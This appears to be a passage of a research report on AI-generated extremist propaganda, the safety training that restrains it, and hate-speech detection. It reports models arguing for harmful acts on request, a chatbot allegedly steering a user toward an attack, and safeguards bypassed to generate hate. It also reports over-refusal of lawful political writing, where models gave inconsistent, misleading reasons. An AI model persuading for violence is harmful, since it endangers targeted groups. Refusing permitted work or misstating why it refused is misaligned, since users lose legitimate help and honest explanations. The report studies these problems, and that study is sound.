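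Baele judges actual use to be more modest than either position suggests. He calls it "sporadic and disjointed" and finds that extremists have not yet built AI into a coherent strategy. Later evidence casts more doubt on "sporadic" than on "disjointed". In December 2025, GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described the use of AI for propaganda and attack planning as already existing "on an ever-growing scale". The increase that CyberWell recorded after June 2025 also suggests that use is growing. But the people in CyberWell's report look more like individual users than members of a coordinated campaign, and one of them was also selling merchandise. For argued text, Baele's description still seems right, though there is little evidence.

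### What has become cheap

The strongest reason to expect more generated text is that it saves labor. Propaganda used to require good writers, translators and time. CREST argued in 2022 that language models were dangerous mainly because they let fewer people produce more propaganda in less time, even if those people still had to correct it. It considered this a greater danger than extremist text produced in bulk at one click.

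In 2014 and 2015, Islamic State relied on translators and multilingual members to publish its material abroad. A current language model can do much of that work for a group without such people. Goldstein and colleagues add that a propagandist could generate many articles with the same message in different words and styles, which readers might mistake for the separate opinions of real people.

Influence operations, which are organised campaigns to sway public opinion in secret, predate these tools. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes how Russia's Internet Research Agency employed a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height in 2016. Its posts reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. In August 2025, an investigator at the firm Alethea told Axios that generative AI was lowering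 the cost of entry, so many more firms could offer such services (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025).

The same example shows the limits of the cost argument. A thousand items a week is only two or three per employee, so writing them can't have been the whole job. The team also had to run 470 pages, accounts and groups. The operation reached a huge audience, but researchers still disagree about what it achieved.

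### A Russian-backed site before and after AI

DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, offers a rare chance to compare one operation before and after it adopted AI. The BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* examined the site's output and found its articles about equally persuasive before and after the change. The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

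Until 20 September, the site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. Its operators then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them. The researchers dated the change from two signs: the text no longer matched other pages, and parts of the operators' instructions appeared in published articles by mistake. One instruction was to take a cynical tone about NATO and the US government. The operators also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

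Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers used the site's more active months as the baseline, because output had slowed in the two months before the switch and using those months would have exaggerated the gain. They could not rule out that other changes inside the operation, such as new staff or money, contributed to the increase.

The increase is surprising, since copying articles was already about the cheapest way to publish. But AI let the site add its own slant to stories from mainstream outlets or translate Russian state media into English, and a search for the wording would no longer lead to the original.

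The researchers also report a wider range of topics, measured by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an article that belongs to topic i, out of 28 topics. With natural logarithms, an article on a single topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The researchers calculated entropy for each article and then averaged the results, so the figure measures how much a typical article mixes topics, and a site with one article on each of the 28 topics would score 0. The broader set of sources is more direct evidence that the site's range grew.

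In the survey behind the finding on persuasiveness, readers' ratings of the site's credibility differed between periods by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used only ten articles from each period, so they could have missed a small loss of quality, but a large one is unlikely.

The site had its greatest successes with carefully invented stories, not with the volume of its output. It helped spread more than a dozen of them, including a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of the US Congress repeated that story. The researchers think the rewritten news served mainly to make the site look real. The wider Russian network had other outlets and social media accounts for spreading the invented stories.

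Wack, the lead researcher, told PsyPost that the results come from a specific campaign and do not apply to campaigns in other settings. An extremist group without state backing could copy DC Weekly's writing process far more easily than its network.

### Readers, persuasion and action

The main reply to the argument from cost is that attention is scarcer than text. A simple model makes the disagreement clearer:

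people who act = readers reached × share persuaded × share of those who act

Suppose an extremist channel has 5,000 readers, an essay persuades 1 per cent of them that violence is justified, and one in a thousand of those eventually commits violence. The expected number of attackers is 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.05. The table shows how this result changes when one of the three factors changes. Every number in the table is invented.

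| Hypothetical change | Readers | Share persuaded | Expected attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One essay | 5,000 | 1% | 0.05 |
| A hundred essays, same readers, no added effect | 5,000 | 1% | 0.05 |
| A more persuasive essay | 5,000 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Translations that find four more audiences of the same size | 25,000 | 1% | 0.25 |
| A famous person shares the essay | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10 |

In this example, writing a hundred times as much achieves nothing by itself, while one influential supporter multiplies the result by 200. Real campaigns seem to have had the same problem. *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025), an NBC News report, covers the analytics company Graphika's study of nine influence operations. All nine had increasingly adopted generative AI, and they often used it badly. In an article by Hanks for The Debrief, Goldstein also warned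 against assuming that a campaign works because it uses AI.

The model leaves out a lot. The shares in the formula depend on who the readers are, and a million casual readers would almost certainly include a smaller proportion of willing attackers than the readers of a channel they had sought out. More text can also increase the effect on a fixed audience through repetition, or give a group more chances for one piece to spread. Besides attacks, the harm includes people coming to condone violence, as 10,000 do in the last row.

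Goldstein and colleagues point out that propagandists who spend less on writing can spend more on distributing it through fake accounts and convincing websites. Models could also run some of those accounts, as Kilcher's bots did. However, 4chan eventually blocked him, and he said his method would not have worked on most other sites because they require logins.

Distribution is mostly not a problem when the reader is the person using the chatbot, because someone with a grievance can ask for arguments that support it without anyone else having to publish them. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), a report by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, treats these private conversations as a new setting for radicalisation, different from exposure to harmful posts on social media. Baele cites the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, whose long exchanges with a Replika chatbot played a part in his plan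 to kill Queen Elizabeth II on Christmas Day 2021.

The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* (2026) describes a lawsuit against Google by the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who took his own life in 2025. The family alleges that Gemini's replies drew him into a delusion and directed him to stage an attack near Miami airport, which did not happen because the truck he was waiting for never came. Google said the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play. The family's claims involve neither a manifesto nor an extremist group. Investigators would need chat logs or similar records to establish that a chatbot helped write an attacker's manifesto, because polished prose alone isn't proof of who or what wrote it.

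## Training models to decline, and what that costs legitimate writers

Developers have five main ways to build restraint into a model. They can train it to refuse, teach it to reason about a written policy, reward it for safe partial answers, filter the text it learns from, or give it instructions in the system prompt. The near-zero attempt rates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that some mix of these can almost entirely stop a model from arguing for violence on request, but nobody appears to have isolated the effect of any one method on long hateful essays. Each method can also make a model less useful to people who study hatred, teach about it or write fiction about it.

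### Refusal training

The simplest refusal training treats every request as either safe or unsafe. The model learns a boundary between the two from enough examples of each, then applies it to new requests.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this boundary is brittle because the model learns to judge what the user seems to want instead of what the answer would contain. The OpenAI team asked the company's o3 model the same technical question about fireworks in two wordings, and it answered one in full and refused the other.

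Apparent intent is a poor guide to requests for hateful text because the way a task is framed can hide a harmful purpose. A harmless request can also sound hostile, as when a worried parent quotes a slur to ask what it means.

The models that did well in APE had gone through several kinds of safety training, so their results don't show how much refusal training contributed.

### Reasoning over a written policy

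In ordinary safety training, the model never sees the rules. People or other models use them to judge its replies, and it has to work out the rules from those judgements. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the text of the policy and has it practise applying the policy before it answers:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
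2. They put the relevant part of the policy into the system prompt, add a sensitive request, and record the model's reasoning and reply.
3. A second model that can see the policy filters out the bad replies.
4. The developers delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them.
5. The model then practises on more requests, and a reward model with access to the policy scores its answers.

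Developers could instead leave the whole policy in the prompt, but *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) argues that long prompts slow the model down and that the model may still miss the relevant instruction.

OpenAI reports that its o1 model outperformed GPT-4o and other 2024 models both at resisting requests designed to bypass safeguards and at answering harmless requests that look alarming. Neither test measured persuasive hateful writing. The method also works with public material. *STAR-1* (2025) drew on the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to write a policy for each of eight categories of harm, then used those policies to generate reasoning and answers for 41,000 harmful requests.

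A written policy could help with hateful essays because it can state a general rule, such as that a case for killing a group is unacceptable in any genre, while a set of examples might never include such an essay. But whoever writes the policy has to think of persuasion, and the model still has to recognise that the rule applies when the argument is polite.

The most direct evidence that reasoning affects persuasion attempts comes from Kowal and colleagues, who ran APE on Gemini 3 Pro at low and high reasoning effort. The model argued for about 90 per cent of the harmful acts at low effort and about 25 per cent at high effort, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

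GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every setting. More reasoning therefore helped a model whose quick replies were unsafe but made no difference to these two, which were already safe when replying quickly. Kowal and colleagues conclude that reasoning effort is not a safety control that works the same way in every model.

Even at high reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Pro wrote arguments for about one in four harmful acts. Longer reasoning takes time and money, so many users will get replies written with little reasoning. This is why OpenAI tests the safety of its everyday ChatGPT models at their lowest reasoning settings. The experiment does not show what Gemini's extra reasoning contained, or whether Google had trained it on a written policy.

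### Safe completion

Safe completion means giving as much help as the rules allow. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers an alternative. During training, two graders score each reply from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and the reward is the product:

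reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a user asks for a pamphlet urging violence against a minority. These invented scores show what the formula would favour:

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the pamphlet | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Writes a vaguer pamphlet that hints at violence | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Declines in one sentence | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Declines and explains how such pamphlets manipulate readers | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

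The explanation earns the highest reward, but the vaguer pamphlet still earns more than the flat refusal. The method therefore depends heavily on the safety grader. If the grader missed the hostility in a calm essay, and the essay scored 0.9 for both safety and helpfulness, the reward would be 0.81 and training would teach the model to write more essays like it.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, which had learned to refuse the older way. The test used about 9,000 sensitive requests from ChatGPT users, and each model answered every request four times.

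Hate made up 13.65 per cent of the requests, or roughly 1,200. Safe completion made replies to openly malicious requests in this category safer in the controlled comparison, and GPT-5's replies to them were also safer than o3's. However, the category also includes harassment and direct attacks, and the researchers did not report results for persuasive essays separately. They also asked people to compare replies to 2,000 requests, but all of those requests were about illegal behaviour.

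Partial answers also work better for some dangerous requests than for others. A model can explain the chemistry of explosives in general terms and leave out the quantities. It can't make an essay in favour of genocide safe by leaving out details, because the argument itself is dangerous. A safe answer has to be a different kind of text, such as an account of where the argument came from and why it is wrong.

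### Why GPT-5 scored below GPT-4o

One independent result seems to count against safe completion. ADL included two closed models in its test of open-weight ones, and the newer model did worse on every measure:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail score, from 0 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Refusal rate | 82% | 69% |
| Harmful content rate | 0% | 26% |
| Evasion rate | 1% | 6% |

ADL suggests safe completion as one reason for GPT-5's lower score, and accepts that the score may not mean its replies were worse. On one request, GPT-4o refused 40 per cent of the time and GPT-5 never did. On another, GPT-4o began with a warning that the topic was sensitive, while GPT-5 usually left out the warning and addressed the prejudiced ideas in its answer.

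The harmful content rate can't settle the question, because ADL's search for words such as "racist" counts against a good explanation of why a claim is racist but not against a one-sentence refusal. A model that replaces refusals with explanations will therefore score as more harmful even if every explanation is sound.

The scoring formula magnifies this problem. ADL varied the weights by request, but fixed weights of 0.3 for refusal and 0.1 for evasion give 0.945 for GPT-4o and 0.745 for GPT-5, close to the published scores. With those weights, the word search accounts for 78 per cent of the gap between the models.

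None of this proves that GPT-5's replies were harmless, and some of the 26 per cent may have been bad by any standard. To find out, reviewers would have to read both models' replies without knowing which model wrote each one and judge whether it made a case for hatred or helped the reader reject it.

APE had the opposite result. GPT-4o argued for 59 of APE's 100 harmful acts, while GPT-5.1, a close relative of GPT-5, argued for almost none. The versions and requests differ, so this doesn't refute ADL's result for GPT-5. But a model that produces no "harmful content" in one test can readily argue for violence in another.

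### Filtering the training data

Developers can also remove hateful text before the model learns from it. A classifier scores each page, and the developer leaves out pages that score above some threshold. A lower threshold removes more propaganda but also more histories, news reports and campaign material against extremism.

If a collection of a billion pages contained two million harmful ones, a filter with the error rates that Mendu and colleagues measured for their sorting method would miss 780,000 harmful pages and wrongly remove about 450,000 others. The real number of mistakes would probably be higher, since harmful pages are so rare on the open web.

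OpenAI filters its training data but describes the process only briefly. Its system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the model and its safety tests, mentions classifiers that reduce harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors, but does not mention hateful arguments. There seems to be no published test of whether removing such arguments from training data makes a large model worse at writing them.

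Filtering training data helps with open-weight models because stripping out a model's refusals doesn't recover extremist jargon or doctrine it never learned. Someone can still add that material by fine-tuning, as Kilcher did with posts from 4chan. A filtered model might also be worse at helping moderators recognise propaganda.

### Instructions in the system prompt

A system prompt is the easiest safeguard to add and to remove. An operator could use one to tell a model to check every assignment for hateful conclusions, similar to the safety check that reduced harmful output in the experiment by Chu and colleagues.

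Of the experiments on the five methods, only that one used hateful text and changed nothing but the safeguard. However, it tested everyday tasks such as translation and summary, not requests to argue for violence. Wu and colleagues found that such instructions can also make a model refuse harmless requests more often.

System prompt instructions also help only when the operator wants them. In APE, the system prompt asked the model to persuade, and a change to Grok's instructions caused the problem there. A model needs some limits that an operator can't override, and those have to come from training.

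| Safeguard | What it changes | Test on persuasive hateful text |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Which requests the model declines | Indirect: APE tests finished models, mostly on other kinds of harm |
| Reasoning over a policy | How the model decides | None published; OpenAI tested other harms and over-refusal |
| Safe completion | How much help the model gives | Partial: requests about hate, without separate results for essays |
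| Filtering of training data | What the model learns from | None published |
| System prompt | Instructions for each conversation | Partial: hateful passages in everyday tasks |

### What the developers' rules allow

The three largest American developers all forbid hateful and extremist propaganda but allow legitimate work on the subject. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, prohibit hateful attacks on protected groups and propaganda for violent extremism. Models may discuss hateful ideas and the history, motives and effects of extremist movements, and may usually translate, summarise or analyse sensitive text that the user supplies.

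Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 bans using Claude to incite or promote violent extremism or hateful behaviour. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Outside a short list of absolute prohibitions, Claude should weigh benefits such as education and creative expression against possible harm. The constitution also says that persuasive writing on request is not lying, so Claude's reason for declining a one-sided essay has to be the harm the essay could do.

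Google's prohibited use policy of December 2024 bans hate speech and incitement to violence, but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Its guidelines for the Gemini app also rule out calls to kill a group and statements that dehumanise people. Google's rules on advocacy of mass harm are at least as explicit as the other two companies', but a rule has little effect unless the model is trained to follow it, and Gemini 3 Pro had by far the worst record of the three companies' models in the February 2026 run of APE.

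Some rules also fit persuasion less well than others. For its safe-completion training, OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity around "meaningful facilitation", which makes a reply unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier, for example by giving procedures or helping to solve a practical problem. A general essay in favour of massacre does neither, so this test alone could allow it, and the rules on hate and extremism have to cover it.

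### What recent system cards report

OpenAI's August 2026 card gives separate results for extremism and hate. The scores are the share of replies that did not break the company's policy:

| Model | Extremism | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 94.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 92.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 update | 94.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 update | 94.3% | 96.5% |
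| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 90.6% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | 92.5% | 96.5% |

OpenAI built the test from difficult conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and ran the models without the additional safeguards used in ChatGPT, so these failure rates do not apply to ordinary use.

OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the June model, although the extremism score fell from 94.3 to 90.6 per cent. Small samples may explain this. Every extremism score in the table matches a test of 53 conversations with three, four or five failures, and every hate score matches a test of 57 conversations with at most two. If those were the sample sizes, the whole fall in the extremism score came from two conversations.

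OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra performed as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across the safety evaluations. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless, judgemental caveats. Astra scored slightly lower than Sol on hateful requests that combined text with images, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Anthropic reports very low rates of both harmful replies and needless refusals. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a LessWrong post reviewing the company's figures, Opus 4.5 gave harmless replies to 99.78 per cent of requests that broke the rules. It refused 0.23 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.13 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 0.05 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Longer reasoning made needless refusals more common. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus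 5 still gave harmless replies to most harmful single requests, with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

Opus 4.5 is also one of the two models that almost never argued for harmful acts in APE. A model can therefore have a low attempt rate without a high rate of needless refusals, at least on the requests Anthropic chose. Opus 4.5's needless refusals were mainly on chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, and the rate could be much higher than the overall figure for a small group of users, such as historians of genocide.

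Models can also make the opposite mistake and trust the stated purpose too much. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 accepted harmless or professional explanations more readily than Opus 4.6, and gave more detail because of them. In one test, however, a series of requests presented as creative writing moved towards violent extremism, and Opus 4.7 recognised early where they were heading, though a single test isn't enough to establish how often it would do so.

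### The Oversight Board's test of political speech

The clearest independent evidence of over-refusal concerns criticism of governments. It comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026, the Board's researchers gave seven requests to ten models from six companies.

Two requests were for political criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two were for text about violence. For each of ten places, the researchers made every request about four targets: an office, a named person, an institution and the government as a whole. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States do not.

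Five repetitions brought the total to 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced a usable response. The researchers sent the requests in English from Australia, through developer interfaces with the optional content filters turned off. Automatic classifiers sorted the replies into refusals and compliance, and agreed with human reviewers on 97 per cent of a separate sample of 390.

On average, the models refused 14 per cent of requests for criticism of authorities in the permissive places and 34 per cent in the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 2.8 to 27, because the study compared only ten places.

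The models differed a great deal:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board's report gives inconsistent refusal rates for some models. Its breakdown for Taiwan gives Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of 25 per cent, but elsewhere the report says this model never refused such a request. The results would agree if the breakdown had swapped the labels of the Google and DeepSeek models. The figures for Claude, Grok and Llama are consistent.

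Models often gave reasons for refusing that they did not apply consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, sometimes with the explanation that it would not make such material about any political leader. Yet it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its refusal is unreliable, so a writer whose request is refused may not learn the real reason.

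Criticism of a government is not hate speech, and the study doesn't show that training against hateful persuasion caused these refusals. The Board could not determine the cause, which might be the training data, later safety training or deliberate policy. The results show that models can refuse requests for lawful writing on sensitive subjects, and that an average refusal rate can hide which subjects are affected. A model that refuses 1 per cent of requests about one set of countries and 30 per cent about another could look acceptable in a test that mainly covered the first.

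### Requests to justify violence

The study also tested two requests much closer to advocacy of mass harm. One was for a reasoned argument that violence against a leader, institution or government was justified, and the other was for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. Models refused these requests 94 per cent of the time for permissive places and 92 per cent for restrictive ones. The Claude, DeepSeek and OpenAI models each refused more than 97 per cent.

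Gemini 3 Flash was the main exception. It wrote a justification of violence 46 per cent of the time, drawing on ideas such as the right to revolution and just war theory. Grok 4 Fast did so 18 per cent of the time.

Gemini 3 Pro refused 96 per cent of the two violent requests combined, but this caution did not carry over to APE, where it argued for 75 per cent of the harmful acts after a plain instruction to persuade. It was also more cautious than Gemini Flash here, the reverse of their order in APE. Differences between the tests might explain these results. The Board asked about governments instead of ordinary people and put its requests in the user's message instead of the system prompt. The reasoning settings may also have differed.

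Not every refusal here was clearly a success. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether people may kill a tyrant, and a student might reasonably ask for the strongest case on each side. An argument for armed resistance to a dictatorship is very different from one for killing a minority, but training may lead a model to decline both.

### Between refusal and compliance

Many useful replies fall between a refusal and the requested text, and researchers score them in incompatible ways. Yuan and colleagues rated helpfulness from 1 for a flat refusal to 4 for a full answer, with 2 for safety education and 3 for a partial answer or useful alternative. The Oversight Board counted a reply as a refusal if it was a neutral flyer, a poem with no criticism, or an opinion that gave both sides without choosing one.

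If a user asked for a critical flyer and the model wrote a balanced summary instead, the response would therefore count as fairly helpful on OpenAI's scale and as a refusal in the Board's study. Both ways of scoring are reasonable, because OpenAI wanted to know whether the user got something safe and useful, and the Board wanted to know whether people could get the political speech they asked for.

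A partial answer helps some writers more than others. A teacher preparing a lesson on Nazi propaganda may get more from an outline of its main claims, with a rebuttal of each, than from a new piece of propaganda. A moderator often needs to know what a coded phrase means and why a post breaks the rules, which a model can explain without writing another post. But a team training a classifier needs many realistic examples, which a cautious model may refuse to write.

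A softened translation of a 1930s pamphlet is useless to a historian. A faithful translation adds little danger because the pamphlet already exists. This is a good reason to treat requests to translate a supplied text differently from requests to write a new one, although someone could also use a model to translate current propaganda for a new audience, as supporters of Islamic State have done.

Novelists are the hardest case because a demagogue's speech has to be persuasive for the book to work, and that persuasiveness makes the text dangerous outside the book. A model can reduce the risk by inventing the group under attack, breaking up the speech with interruptions, and showing a listener's doubts or the speech's consequences. These choices make the speech harder to reuse, but a determined user could still cut out everything around it, and some novelists would reasonably object to a model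 deciding how their scene should go.

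## Detecting and answering the text once it is written

After someone publishes a hateful essay, a platform can try to detect it and other people can reply to it. Classifiers miss much more hate when it takes the form of an argument. In the most direct test so far, 12 systems detected an average of 77 per cent of overtly hateful posts, but only 44 per cent of reasoned texts expressing the same views. The few tests on whole essays use old models. Replies can lead some people to delete hateful posts, but the experiment that found this studied short tweets.

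### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A hate speech classifier scores each text, usually from 0 to 1, with higher scores for text that looks more hateful. A platform chooses a threshold, such as 0.5, and flags every text that scores at or above it. It can then delete the flagged posts, show them to fewer people or send them to human moderators.

A lower threshold catches more hateful posts but also flags more harmless ones. Researchers use two measures to describe the result:

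precision = hateful posts flagged / all posts flagged

recall = hateful posts flagged / all hateful posts

Suppose a platform has a million posts, of which 1,000 are hateful, and its classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The table compares two levels of recall.

| | 90% recall | 50% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 900 | 500 |
| Hateful posts missed | 100 | 500 |
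| Harmless posts flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 4.8% |

Even at 90 per cent recall, about eleven of every twelve flagged posts are harmless, because there are 999 harmless posts for each hateful one. Recall could fall to 50 per cent if writers switched from insults to arguments that the classifier recognises less well. Moderators would then have to read about 21 flagged posts, rather than 12, to find a hateful one, and half the hateful posts would never reach them. For close to half of flagged posts to be hateful at 90 per cent recall, the platform would need to cut its false alarm rate from about 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

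Published scores usually look much better than this because researchers tend to test classifiers on collections in which about half the texts are hateful. Many report F1, a single score that is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

### HateBench

For the first systematic test of detectors on machine-written hate speech, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HATEBENCH*, collected 7,838 texts about 34 identity groups from six language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT. Three specialists labelled them by hand and judged 3,641 to be hateful. The team then ran eight detectors on the texts. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes:

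| Detector | All six models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 |
| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.813 | 0.606 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.598 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.613 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.584 |

The overall scores are fairly good, and the detectors generally did better on machine-written text than on human posts from social media. But they would produce a lot of false alarms on a real platform. Going by its published figures, TweetHate, the best detector, wrongly flagged about 8.5 per cent of the harmless texts. At that rate, it would flag about 85,000 harmless posts in the million-post example, and fewer than 1 per cent of its flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate would probably be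 lower in practice, since all the harmless texts in HateBench are about identity groups and most ordinary posts are not.

Every detector did worse on GPT-4's texts than on GPT-3.5's, although TweetHate's results hardly changed. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to GPT-4's writing, which by their measures was harder to read and less natural. It also contained a lot of profanity, even in friendly texts. Profanity appeared in 53 per cent of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17 per cent of GPT-3.5's. Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts fell from 0.815 to 0.463, so much of the drop came from false alarms.

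The profanity may be a product of the experiment. More than nine-tenths of the hateful texts came from models whose safeguards the researchers had bypassed. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) report in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* that models under those conditions swear even in text that isn't hateful. Shen and colleagues also found that deliberately disguising hateful text can get most of it past leading detectors.

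Becker and colleagues repeated the study with current versions of the detectors. They largely reproduced the overall scores, and OpenAI's newer moderation model showed the same gap, scoring 0.941 on GPT-3.5's texts and 0.658 on GPT-4's. When they tried to generate new texts, GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b wrote nothing hateful, while Mistral 7B, an older open-weight model, wrote hateful text in 1,253 of 1,836 attempts. The evidence that detection gets worse with newer models therefore comes mainly from one pair of OpenAI models, both now old. It is unknown how well detectors would recognise hateful text by the leading models of late 2026.

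The second study also shows that a threshold chosen for overall performance can work badly for one group. Becker and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its best overall F1 score. At that threshold, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones, including praise. The problem disappeared when they used the original team's thresholds.

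HateBench says little about essays. Its texts average 66 words, and the requests behind them did not ask for a developed argument.

### Commercial moderation services

Many websites send each post to a commercial service instead of running their own classifier. The service returns scores for categories such as hate or threats, and the website chooses its own thresholds. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five of these services between March and August 2024, using more than five million queries and four collections of labelled text. The table compares Civil Comments, where the hate is mostly explicit, with ToxiGen, where it is implicit. Half of each collection is harmless.

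| Service | Explicit hate missed | False alarms | Implicit hate missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 7.5% | 51.9% | 7.2% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 75.4% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 17.1% | 33.2% | 5.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 28.1% | 20.4% | 63.9% | 16.4% |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 58.4% | 35.5% | 39.1% |

All five services missed more implicit hate than explicit hate. Google's low miss rate for explicit hate is weak evidence that it detects hate well, because it also flagged more than half of the harmless texts. OpenAI's figure of 33.2 per cent is probably a mistake, since the audit gives OpenAI's accuracy on ToxiGen as 70.3 per cent, which implies a miss rate of about 54 per cent.

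ToxiGen is partly machine-generated, so its hateful statements may differ from those people write. But the services also missed between 22 and 55 per cent of the hateful posts in a collection of real posts containing implicit hate and stereotypes.

A poor choice of threshold explains part of the failure. On ToxiGen, Perspective gave a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83 per cent of the time, yet it flagged only a quarter of the hateful texts. A lower threshold would have caught many more, but it would also have flagged some harmless texts. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on setting thresholds.

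In 2022, Hartvigsen and colleagues introduced ToxiGen, an early use of a language model to produce implicit hate speech for detection research. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports their finding that standard toxicity classifiers did worse on implicit hate than on explicit hate. Machine-generated examples are useful for training as well as testing, because finding and labelling subtle human examples is slow and expensive. However, a classifier may learn patterns specific to the model that wrote its examples and do worse on text from other models or from people.

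### Relying on words

Detectors make these mistakes largely because they respond to particular words. Shen and colleagues replaced one word at a time and measured how much each detector's score changed. The most influential words were mostly names of groups, such as "gay" and "whites", and derogatory words such as "inferior" and "burden". Hartmann and colleagues found that positive words such as "lucky" and "health" could lead a service to pass a hateful statement as harmless.

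A detector that works this way can miss a politely worded essay, as Perspective missed fear speech on Gab. An argument for expelling a minority may use respectable words such as "safety", "tradition" and "public health" throughout, and may refer to the group indirectly.

The same tendency produces false alarms when people quote or discuss hate. A historian describing Nazi propaganda has to name its targets and repeat some of its claims, and someone condemning a slur often has to quote it. Hartmann and colleagues examined a sample of the services' mistakes by hand. Replies to hate speech made up 6 to 9 per cent of the false alarms, depending on the service, and descriptive statements another 9 to 35 per cent. Google flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

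Language models used as classifiers have a similar problem. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found that they made the most mistakes on statements that oppose hate, such as a sentence that quotes a bigot to criticise him.

### Reasoned hostility

Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, measured the difference between crude and reasoned hate directly. They paired 4,745 overtly hateful posts with short texts that support the same hostile view through apparently reasonable claims. The collection covers 28 target groups. The team ran 12 systems on both versions, including these:

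| System | Overt hate detected | Reasoned version detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0% | 35.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82.2% | 61.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% | 48.9% |
| HateBERT (IMSyPP version) | 77.9% | 38.0% |
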